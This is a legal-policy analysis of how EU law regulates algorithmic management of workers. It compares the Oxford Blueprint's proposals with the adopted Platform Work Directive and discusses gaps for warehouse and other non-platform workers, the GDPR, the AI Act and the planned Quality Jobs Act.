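The ban on harmful purposes is probably the Blueprint's most valuable addition, but a purpose is harder to prove than a type of data. An inspector can check whether a database records workers' moods, but a company that scores workers on how likely they are to unionise can claim that the score predicts staff turnover. The category of "other context-specific harmful purposes" could also leave employers unsure of what they may do. The Blueprint suggests listing the banned practices in an annex that legislators can update, which would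 help reduce that uncertainty.

The Blueprint accepts more legal grounds for using a system than the proposal does. A platform required by law to record drivers' working hours could rely on that duty, and any employer could use a system to protect someone's life. But the Blueprint excludes consent, because employees can rarely refuse freely, and "legitimate interest", because an employer can justify almost any monitoring as good for the business. It also requires that a system can do what the employer uses it for. Software sold as a way to assess job applicants from 30 seconds of video would probably fail this test.

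#### Information that somebody can use

The notice to individuals could include eleven kinds of information, among them every input and variable, the extent of human involvement and the name of any outside supplier. The notice should also be concise, which seems hard to reconcile with including all eleven. The authors recognise that too much information could overload people, and suggest that legislators limit its type and amount.

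Their plan for representatives is a better solution. Few couriers would read a list of every variable in the app, but a union can pay someone to do it. With the workers' consent, representatives could also receive individual data continuously and in machine-readable form. This would have helped in the Uber access case, where drivers had to request their data individually. Representatives could also spot problems that no single worker can see, such as lower average pay for women, and bring a claim for the whole group.

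#### Dismissal and review

The Blueprint repeats the argument about contractual necessity more cautiously, calling the lawfulness of automated dismissal "ambiguous". It requires a human in the loop only for dismissal, because dismissal is uniquely harmful, existing law already has to identify when it happens, and the GDPR's exceptions leave the legal position unclear. It adds that if humans had to approve a large share of all decisions, they would probably do so without properly reviewing them.

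The concern is sensible, but the rule is narrow. A platform could stop sending orders to our courier, and she would lose her income without being dismissed. The option also refers to ending an employment relationship, so it would not clearly protect a self-employed courier whose account the software closes.

In these cases she would depend on review after the loop, where the Blueprint improves on Article 8. The proposal required a platform to correct a decision only if it infringed the courier's rights. Under the Blueprint, the employer would also have to correct a decision based on wrong facts or faulty reasoning. If a GPS error made the courier look late and she lost a bonus, she might struggle to name a right the platform had infringed, but she could easily show that the facts were wrong. In *Regulating AI at Work*, a policy brief that restates the eight options, Adams-Prassl (2026) describes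 a more serious kind of error. Screening companies run automated searches of criminal records for employers, and their reports frequently contain mistakes such as confusing the applicant with another person.

The Blueprint would extend this right to every decision that software takes or supports, but it sets no deadline for the review. The proposal's one-week limit was better for a courier with a blocked account. A large platform might also receive so many requests about minor decisions that its reviewers would start rubber-stamping them, which is the problem the Blueprint was meant to avoid with a human in the loop.

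#### Before and above the loop

Consultation "before the loop", meaning before a system is put to use, is meant to catch problems while they are still easy to fix. Employers seldom design their own software, but they usually customise it, and Adams-Prassl and his co-authors think workers' representatives should be consulted at that point. Microsoft could not consult every workforce that uses Teams, its office communication software, but an employer could consult its own staff on which monitoring features to switch on.

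To show what is at stake, the authors cite a 2021 industry survey in which 88% of 1,250 American employers had dismissed workers after introducing monitoring software. They presume the software had revealed that people were spending work time on other things. We can't tell from this figure how many workers lost their jobs, or whether consultation would have saved any of those jobs. Adams-Prassl's 2026 brief includes more useful evidence for consultation. BT, the British telecommunications company, used input from the workers concerned to develop a system for assigning repair jobs. The company achieved the savings it had hoped for, and the workers kept some influence over their schedules.

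The yearly impact assessment builds on the first amendment of 2022. The authors wanted it because they knew their bans would not cover many harmful uses. Employers would assess their own systems, which would give them a reason to play down the risks. To counter this, representatives and regulators would get the full assessment, and the public would get a version without confidential details.

### Co-determination and psychosocial risks

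The Blueprint appeared in a special issue of the journal, and two other articles in that issue proposed additions. In *Collective regulation of algorithmic management*, Adams and Wenckebach (2023) argue for co-determination, under which an employer needs the agreement of the workers' representatives. A platform that only has to consult its couriers can introduce a new rating system despite their objections, whereas co-determination would require it to negotiate. German works councils, the elected bodies that represent a firm's employees, already have such a right over technology that monitors staff.

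The two positions are closer than they look, because the Blueprint calls consultation a minimum and would add algorithmic management to co-determination rights wherever these exist. They differ over countries that have no such rights. Adams and Wenckebach want to create the conditions for co-determination across the EU, though they also discuss the limits of imposing it by law. Their criticism seems right about bargaining power. But co-determination needs an organised workforce, and couriers who never meet one another may have no representatives to exercise it. In that case, the proposal at least provided for consulting the workers directly.

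In *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers*, Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue (2023) focus on psychosocial risks, such as stress from constant monitoring, a faster pace of work or the fear of losing one's account. They argue that EU law relies mostly on making technology safe at the design stage, but that many of these risks appear only in use. For example, an app may pass every test before its launch and still exhaust couriers once it starts to shorten delivery times. As evidence that such systems affect the employment relationship, they cite five online experiments in which people trusted an employer less when algorithms had more power over decisions. Lower trust in an experiment does not show harm to health, so this evidence supports their concern only indirectly.

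Cefaliello and colleagues' criticism applies more to existing and draft EU law than to the Blueprint. The Blueprint's impact assessment takes place every year and explicitly includes psychosocial risks. But if an app's delivery targets become impossible in February and the next assessment is in December, a courier may have to wait ten months for a review. Cefaliello and colleagues would let workers report a risk at any time and oblige the employer to reassess the system if the reports indicated a significant danger. Workers could also appeal to the health and safety authority. These measures would be a useful addition and would fit easily into the Blueprint's eighth option. Adams-Prassl's 2026 brief nevertheless keeps the yearly assessment, and its seventh option is still information and consultation.

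## The adopted rules on algorithmic management and the gaps that remain, 2024 to 2026

The adopted Directive contains most of what Abraha, Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth asked for in their 2022 post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs. The table compares their four proposed amendments with the final text.

| Amendment of 2022 | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Document assessments, review them by a fixed deadline and show them on request | Article 10: an evaluation at least every two years; representatives take part and receive the results, workers and authorities can ask for them | Adopted |
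| 2. A human in every decision to terminate | Article 10(5): a human decides on any restriction, suspension or termination of a contract or account, or anything equally harmful | Adopted and widened |
| 3. No predicting whether people will exercise their legal rights | Article 7: no use of personal data to predict the exercise of fundamental rights | Mostly adopted |
| 4. Protection from undue pressure for the self-employed too | Article 12: protection for "platform workers" only | Not adopted |

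Two years between assessments is a long time when an app can change its delivery targets overnight, and the 2023 Blueprint proposed an assessment every year. Article 8 also requires a data protection impact assessment. The platform must seek the views of the people who work through it and give the assessment to workers' representatives.

The ban on prediction in Article 7 is narrower than the three authors' amendment, which would have covered all rights under EU or national law. Article 7 covers only fundamental rights, such as freedom of association and collective bargaining, and applies only to personal data. A platform could probably still use anonymous data to predict which districts would strike, which is the problem the Blueprint had tried to solve.

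Article 12 still leaves out the self-employed. The Directive reserves the term "platform workers" for people who have, or are deemed to have, an employment relationship, and the preamble confirms that health and safety rights do not extend to anyone else. A misclassified courier therefore has to establish her status before she can use the ban. Fredman, Du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Work for Platform Workers*, call this divide artificial. They point out that the Council adopted a non-binding recommendation on the health and safety of the self-employed in 2003.

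Other changes to the draft strengthened some protections and weakened others. Workers' representatives now receive a full description of the software before the platform starts using it, without having to ask for it as they would have under the draft. The platform pays for their expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country, down from 500 in the draft. Couriers can take their ratings to a competitor. But the negotiators dropped the rule that a platform could process only data strictly necessary for the contract. The preamble rules out consent as a basis for processing, but the Directive does not exclude "legitimate interest", which the Blueprint would have excluded. Where couriers have no representatives, the platform only has to inform them about new software, whereas the draft would have required it to consult them.

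### Did the Oxford proposals shape the text?

The Oxford Faculty of Law writes in its profile of Adams-Prassl that the Directive adopted several aspects of the Blueprint, and he made much the same claim in a letter of February 2025. The Directive does contain things the Blueprint recommended, but it is much harder to show that they were included because of the Blueprint.

The dates are a problem for the stronger claim. The Blueprint appeared in April 2023, but Fredman and colleagues record that Parliament's report of December 2022 had already strengthened the rules on human oversight, data protection and collective representation. The post of May 2022 came early enough to influence that report, but other groups were also lobbying. Privacy International, which campaigns against intrusive surveillance, called for more human review in amendments it submitted, and Fairwork published recommendations.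 Some of the Blueprint's options, such as the right to an explanation, were in the Commission's draft from the start.

The ban on prediction is the best textual evidence that the team influenced the directive. In its 2022 post, the team proposed outlawing "predicting the exercise of legal rights", and Article 7 forbids platforms to process personal data "to predict the exercise of fundamental rights". The similarity could come from a common source, but the University of Oxford says the team also assisted legislators. The team probably contributed to the text, though we can't tell whether any particular rule would be missing without its work.

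### A deactivation under Article 10(5)

Suppose a courier lives in one of the few countries that transposed the Directive on time. Fraud-detection software flags her for renting out her account because the app recorded her in two places at once. The software may flag her, but under Article 10(5) a human must decide whether to suspend her. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule makes no exception for contractual necessity or consent.

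The platform also can't avoid the rule by leaving a courier's account open and sending her no orders. The preamble defines a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. Covering restrictions improves on the Blueprint, which required a human decision only for dismissal. It is less clear whether the rule applies when software gradually sends fewer orders to couriers with low ratings. Read literally, the definition might require a human decision there too, and platforms would then have to change much of their routine ranking.

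Under Article 11, the courier must receive written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and she can discuss them with a contact person. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the original decision. These deadlines are poorly coordinated, because if she asks for a review a week after the suspension, the correction is due a week before the reply. Like the draft, Article 11 excludes "business users", but Article 10(5) does not, so a courier in that group is still entitled to a human decision.

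#### When the manager just clicks "approve"

Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to suspend an account, but does not define what taking the decision involves. For example, a manager might see the words "account sharing, 97% likely" and approve the suspension in four seconds without opening the location data. Article 10(2) requires the people who oversee and evaluate the systems to have competence, training and the authority to overrule the software, but does not explicitly require the same of a manager who suspends an account.

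A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice helps to fill this gap. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This applies even though the other company makes the final choice. By the same logic, producing our courier's fraud score would itself be an automated decision.

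The analogy with SCHUFA is good but imperfect, because that case concerned a score that one company passed to another, while a platform may run its own software. The Court was also interpreting the GDPR, not Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive. In a June 2026 policy brief, Adams-Prassl reads the judgment broadly, as covering any human in the loop who draws strongly on an automated output. His reading goes further than the Court's formal answer. In 2025, he wrote that SCHUFA had added to the confusion about Article 22 of the GDPR.

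Reliance on the software also seems the wrong thing to measure on its own, because a careful manager will usually agree with software that is usually right. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, which Adams-Prassl included in the materials for a 2025 seminar, offers a better test. Human involvement must be more than token, and the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. On this test, the manager who clicked after four seconds has not taken the decision, but a manager who checks the location log and rings the courier has, even if she agrees with the software.

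A court should probably reach the same result under Article 10(5). The preamble presents the rule as an addition to the GDPR, so it would make little sense for it to require less human involvement than the GDPR does. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already dismissed Uber's human reviews as symbolic under the GDPR.

The courier will struggle to get proof because she can't see how long the manager looked at her case or how often managers overrule the software. The adopted text is better on this point than the draft, which let authorities order disclosure only in disputes about employment status. According to the preamble, courts and authorities should now be able to demand evidence in proceedings about any right under the Directive, and that should include the platform's logs.

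A real human decision to close an account can still be unfair, and Fredman and colleagues object that the Directive does not require a valid reason for one. They add that workers cannot challenge the platform's reasons, which is slightly overstated, because the courier can ask for a review. But, as under the draft, the platform has to correct the decision only if it infringed her rights, not simply because the facts were wrong. National dismissal law may help her if she is an employee, but if she is self-employed, she may have only her contract and the general law.

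### Doubts about a general right to a human decision

Adams-Prassl presented *Should we ban automated decisions?* at New York University in March 2025. It is a discussion outline and not a finished article.

Part of the argument against a general right to a human decision is that consumer credit, healthcare, public services and employment differ too much for a single rule, which would be too abstract to apply consistently, too detailed to make sense everywhere, or both. National courts and data protection authorities already disagree about when a decision is "solely" automated. It isn't even settled whether Article 22 gives individuals a right or bans a practice outright.

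Adams-Prassl also argues that human intervention can make matters worse. He cites the "MABA-MABA trap" described by the American legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, which is named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that a human and a machine together will combine their strengths, when they may combine their weaknesses. A tired manager might approve the software's mistakes about most couriers, but overrule a correct decision about one she dislikes.

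The outline would replace broad bans with rules for each context. The law could still ban automating particular decisions, such as ending an employment contract, and rely on humans before, after or above the loop for others. Adams-Prassl calls the development of the Directive "a good case study" in regulating this way. The Directive roughly follows this pattern, since it requires a human to decide on a suspension, but requires only an explanation and a possible review when an order is allocated.

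On dismissal, the outline is consistent with the position of 2022, when Abraha, Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth also did not want a human in every decision. But in 2022 they treated Article 22's exception for contracts as a gap that left workers exposed, while Adams-Prassl now doubts the general rule itself. He wrote the outline alone, so we shouldn't attribute this doubt to the other two.

If humans often add nothing or do harm, it isn't obvious why the ban should be kept for dismissal, where they would decide the most serious cases. The best answer is probably that accuracy is not the only aim. Adams-Prassl's 2026 brief argues that managerial decisions made without human involvement, such as disciplinary ones, can violate a person's dignity. A human decision also leaves somebody responsible for it. These reasons apply much more strongly to losing a job than to the allocation of a single order.

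In the Oxford Faculty of Law profile, Adams-Prassl notes that the UK was to lose its general right to a human decision in January 2026 and calls for alternative protections. If a country removes this right before creating the alternatives, its workers will be worse off, even if Adams-Prassl is correct about the right's weaknesses.

Privacy International wanted human review of every platform decision that affects working conditions. It describes the aim as checking that the system's parameters and logic are correct, and a team could do much of that before launch and at regular intervals. Reviewing every order the app offers, as a literal reading would require, seems unworkable. The disagreement is then about decisions of medium importance, such as a change in pay rates. If the app cuts a courier's rate by 15%, the Directive lets her demand an explanation, but it probably does not require a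 human to approve the cut first. That is acceptable for a small loss that the platform can easily refund, but less so if she needs the money for rent that week.

### Gaps for platform workers themselves

Fredman and colleagues assess the Directive using Fairwork's ratings of more than 700 platforms. They are independent of Adams-Prassl's team, although Fredman is in the same Oxford faculty and Fairwork had lobbied for changes. They welcome that data rights do not depend on employment status, and consider the limits on the use of personal data the most extensive protection in the text. Such rules were clearly needed, since in 2023 fewer than a quarter of the platforms Fairwork rated could show that workers had a clear way to reach a human representative or any due process for decisions about them. These ratings cover many countries outside the EU, so the European figure may differ.

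They are more critical of the rules on discrimination. A platform must act if its evaluation finds a "high risk of discrimination", but the Directive does not define that phrase, so platforms can largely set their own standard. They also take a point made by Veale and colleagues further, claiming that the limits on data make patterns of discrimination impossible to detect. This seems overstated. Article 7 bans platforms from inferring characteristics such as ethnic origin or disability, but sex is not on its list, so a platform could still compare what men and women earn.

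Their broadest objection is that data rights matter less than pay. Explaining the fee formula does not raise the fee, and a courier who lives from week to week may not risk a dispute with the platform. This is a fair criticism of the chapter on algorithmic management taken alone. The Directive's main answer to low pay is the presumption of employment, which can give people access to the minimum wage. But the authors point out that minimum wage laws usually assume the employer pays for the equipment, while couriers often buy their own bicycles and fuel.

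### The same software outside platforms

A warehouse worker's scanner may count the items she picks each hour and recommend her dismissal if she is too slow. The software does much the same as the courier's app, but Articles 7 to 12 do not protect her because she doesn't work through a platform.

Adams-Prassl has made this criticism more consistently than any other. In December 2021, Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl wrote on Verfassungsblog that workers outside the platform economy would receive "scant protection", and mentioned Amazon's warehouses and the remote monitoring of office staff. They suggested that legislators could still widen the proposal, since Spain's rules on algorithmic management covered all employers. In January 2023, three months before the Blueprint, they called for a broader directive in WIRED with Silberman and Abraha. The negotiators kept the narrow scope, and Adams-Prassl's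 2026 brief repeats the objection.

Many workers may be affected. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an EU survey from October in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies and mid-caps used AI or algorithmic management. The figure combines the two, so the share that manages staff by software could be lower, but 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. They also cite a Eurofound study that associates such monitoring with exhaustion and job strain, though the monitoring may not be the cause, since employers may monitor stressful jobs more.

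#### Why the GDPR and the AI Act are not enough

According to the Adams-Prassl brief, the GDPR has gaps on collective harms, anonymous data, inaccurate processing, inferences and consent. For example, the warehouse could use anonymous averages to raise the target for a whole shift. No individual's data would be at issue, but everybody would have to work faster. Aloisi and De Stefano add that a system can respect every privacy rule and still set unreasonable targets.

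The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, normally classifies algorithmic management as high-risk. The brief objects that some software is too simple to count as AI, which might include a rule that flags anyone who picks fewer than 80 items an hour. It also criticises the Act as product safety law that does not adapt to how an employer uses a system and gives individuals no meaningful rights. The last point is somewhat harsh, because Article 86 provides a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. But the Act does not give the warehouse worker a general right to have a human decide on her dismissal.

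In 2021, Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl objected that the AI Act would stop member states from adding their own rules. That objection is now much weaker, because Article 2(11) of the final Act allows member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. A government can therefore protect warehouse workers without waiting for the EU, although companies operating in several countries would then face different rules.

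#### What the 2026 brief would extend

The Blueprint's eight options, which the brief restates, would give our warehouse worker a human decision on her dismissal and a right to have factual errors corrected. The brief also suggests adding a point to Directive 2002/14, the EU's general law on informing and consulting employees, to give her representatives a say before the employer buys or changes the system. This is sensible because employers and representatives already know the procedures.

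The brief's use of California as a model is less convincing. It describes several rules as Californian employment law, but its notes cite only a bill, AB-1651. More importantly, none of the eight options expressly bans undue pressure, although in 2022 the three authors wanted to extend that ban. If the warehouse sets an impossible target, the worker could demand an explanation and her representatives could raise it in the yearly assessment. But a courier with employee status could argue that such a target is itself unlawful under Article 12.

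### Plans for all workplaces

The EU institutions have moved towards the same goal. The European Commission published a study in 2025. Privacy International reports that in June of that year, Parliament's employment committee published a draft report recommending a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces. In March 2026, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), which advises the EU institutions, adopted an opinion on the subject. On its policy page *Future of Work in Europe*, the Commission writes that algorithmic management must be transparent and subject to human oversight.

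The main route to further rules on algorithmic management is the planned Quality Jobs Act, on which the Commission opened a second round of consultation in July 2026. On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped to see it adopted in early December with a chapter on algorithmic management. They want the act to require risk assessments and independent human review, ban intrusive surveillance and keep employers responsible for software they buy from others.

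Most of this agrees with Adams-Prassl's brief, but Aloisi and De Stefano emphasize collective bargaining more. They argue that workers gain no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it. The brief, like the Blueprint, recommends only consultation in countries without stronger rights. The evidence Aloisi and De Stefano cite does not settle this disagreement. In an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. This is encouraging for consultation, but we can't tell from three firms in a country with strong works councils how well it would work elsewhere.

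Even after the Commission adopts the Act, it will be only a proposal. The Platform Work Directive took almost three years to pass, and governments then had about two more to transpose it. At that pace, the warehouse worker would get her new rights towards the end of 2031.
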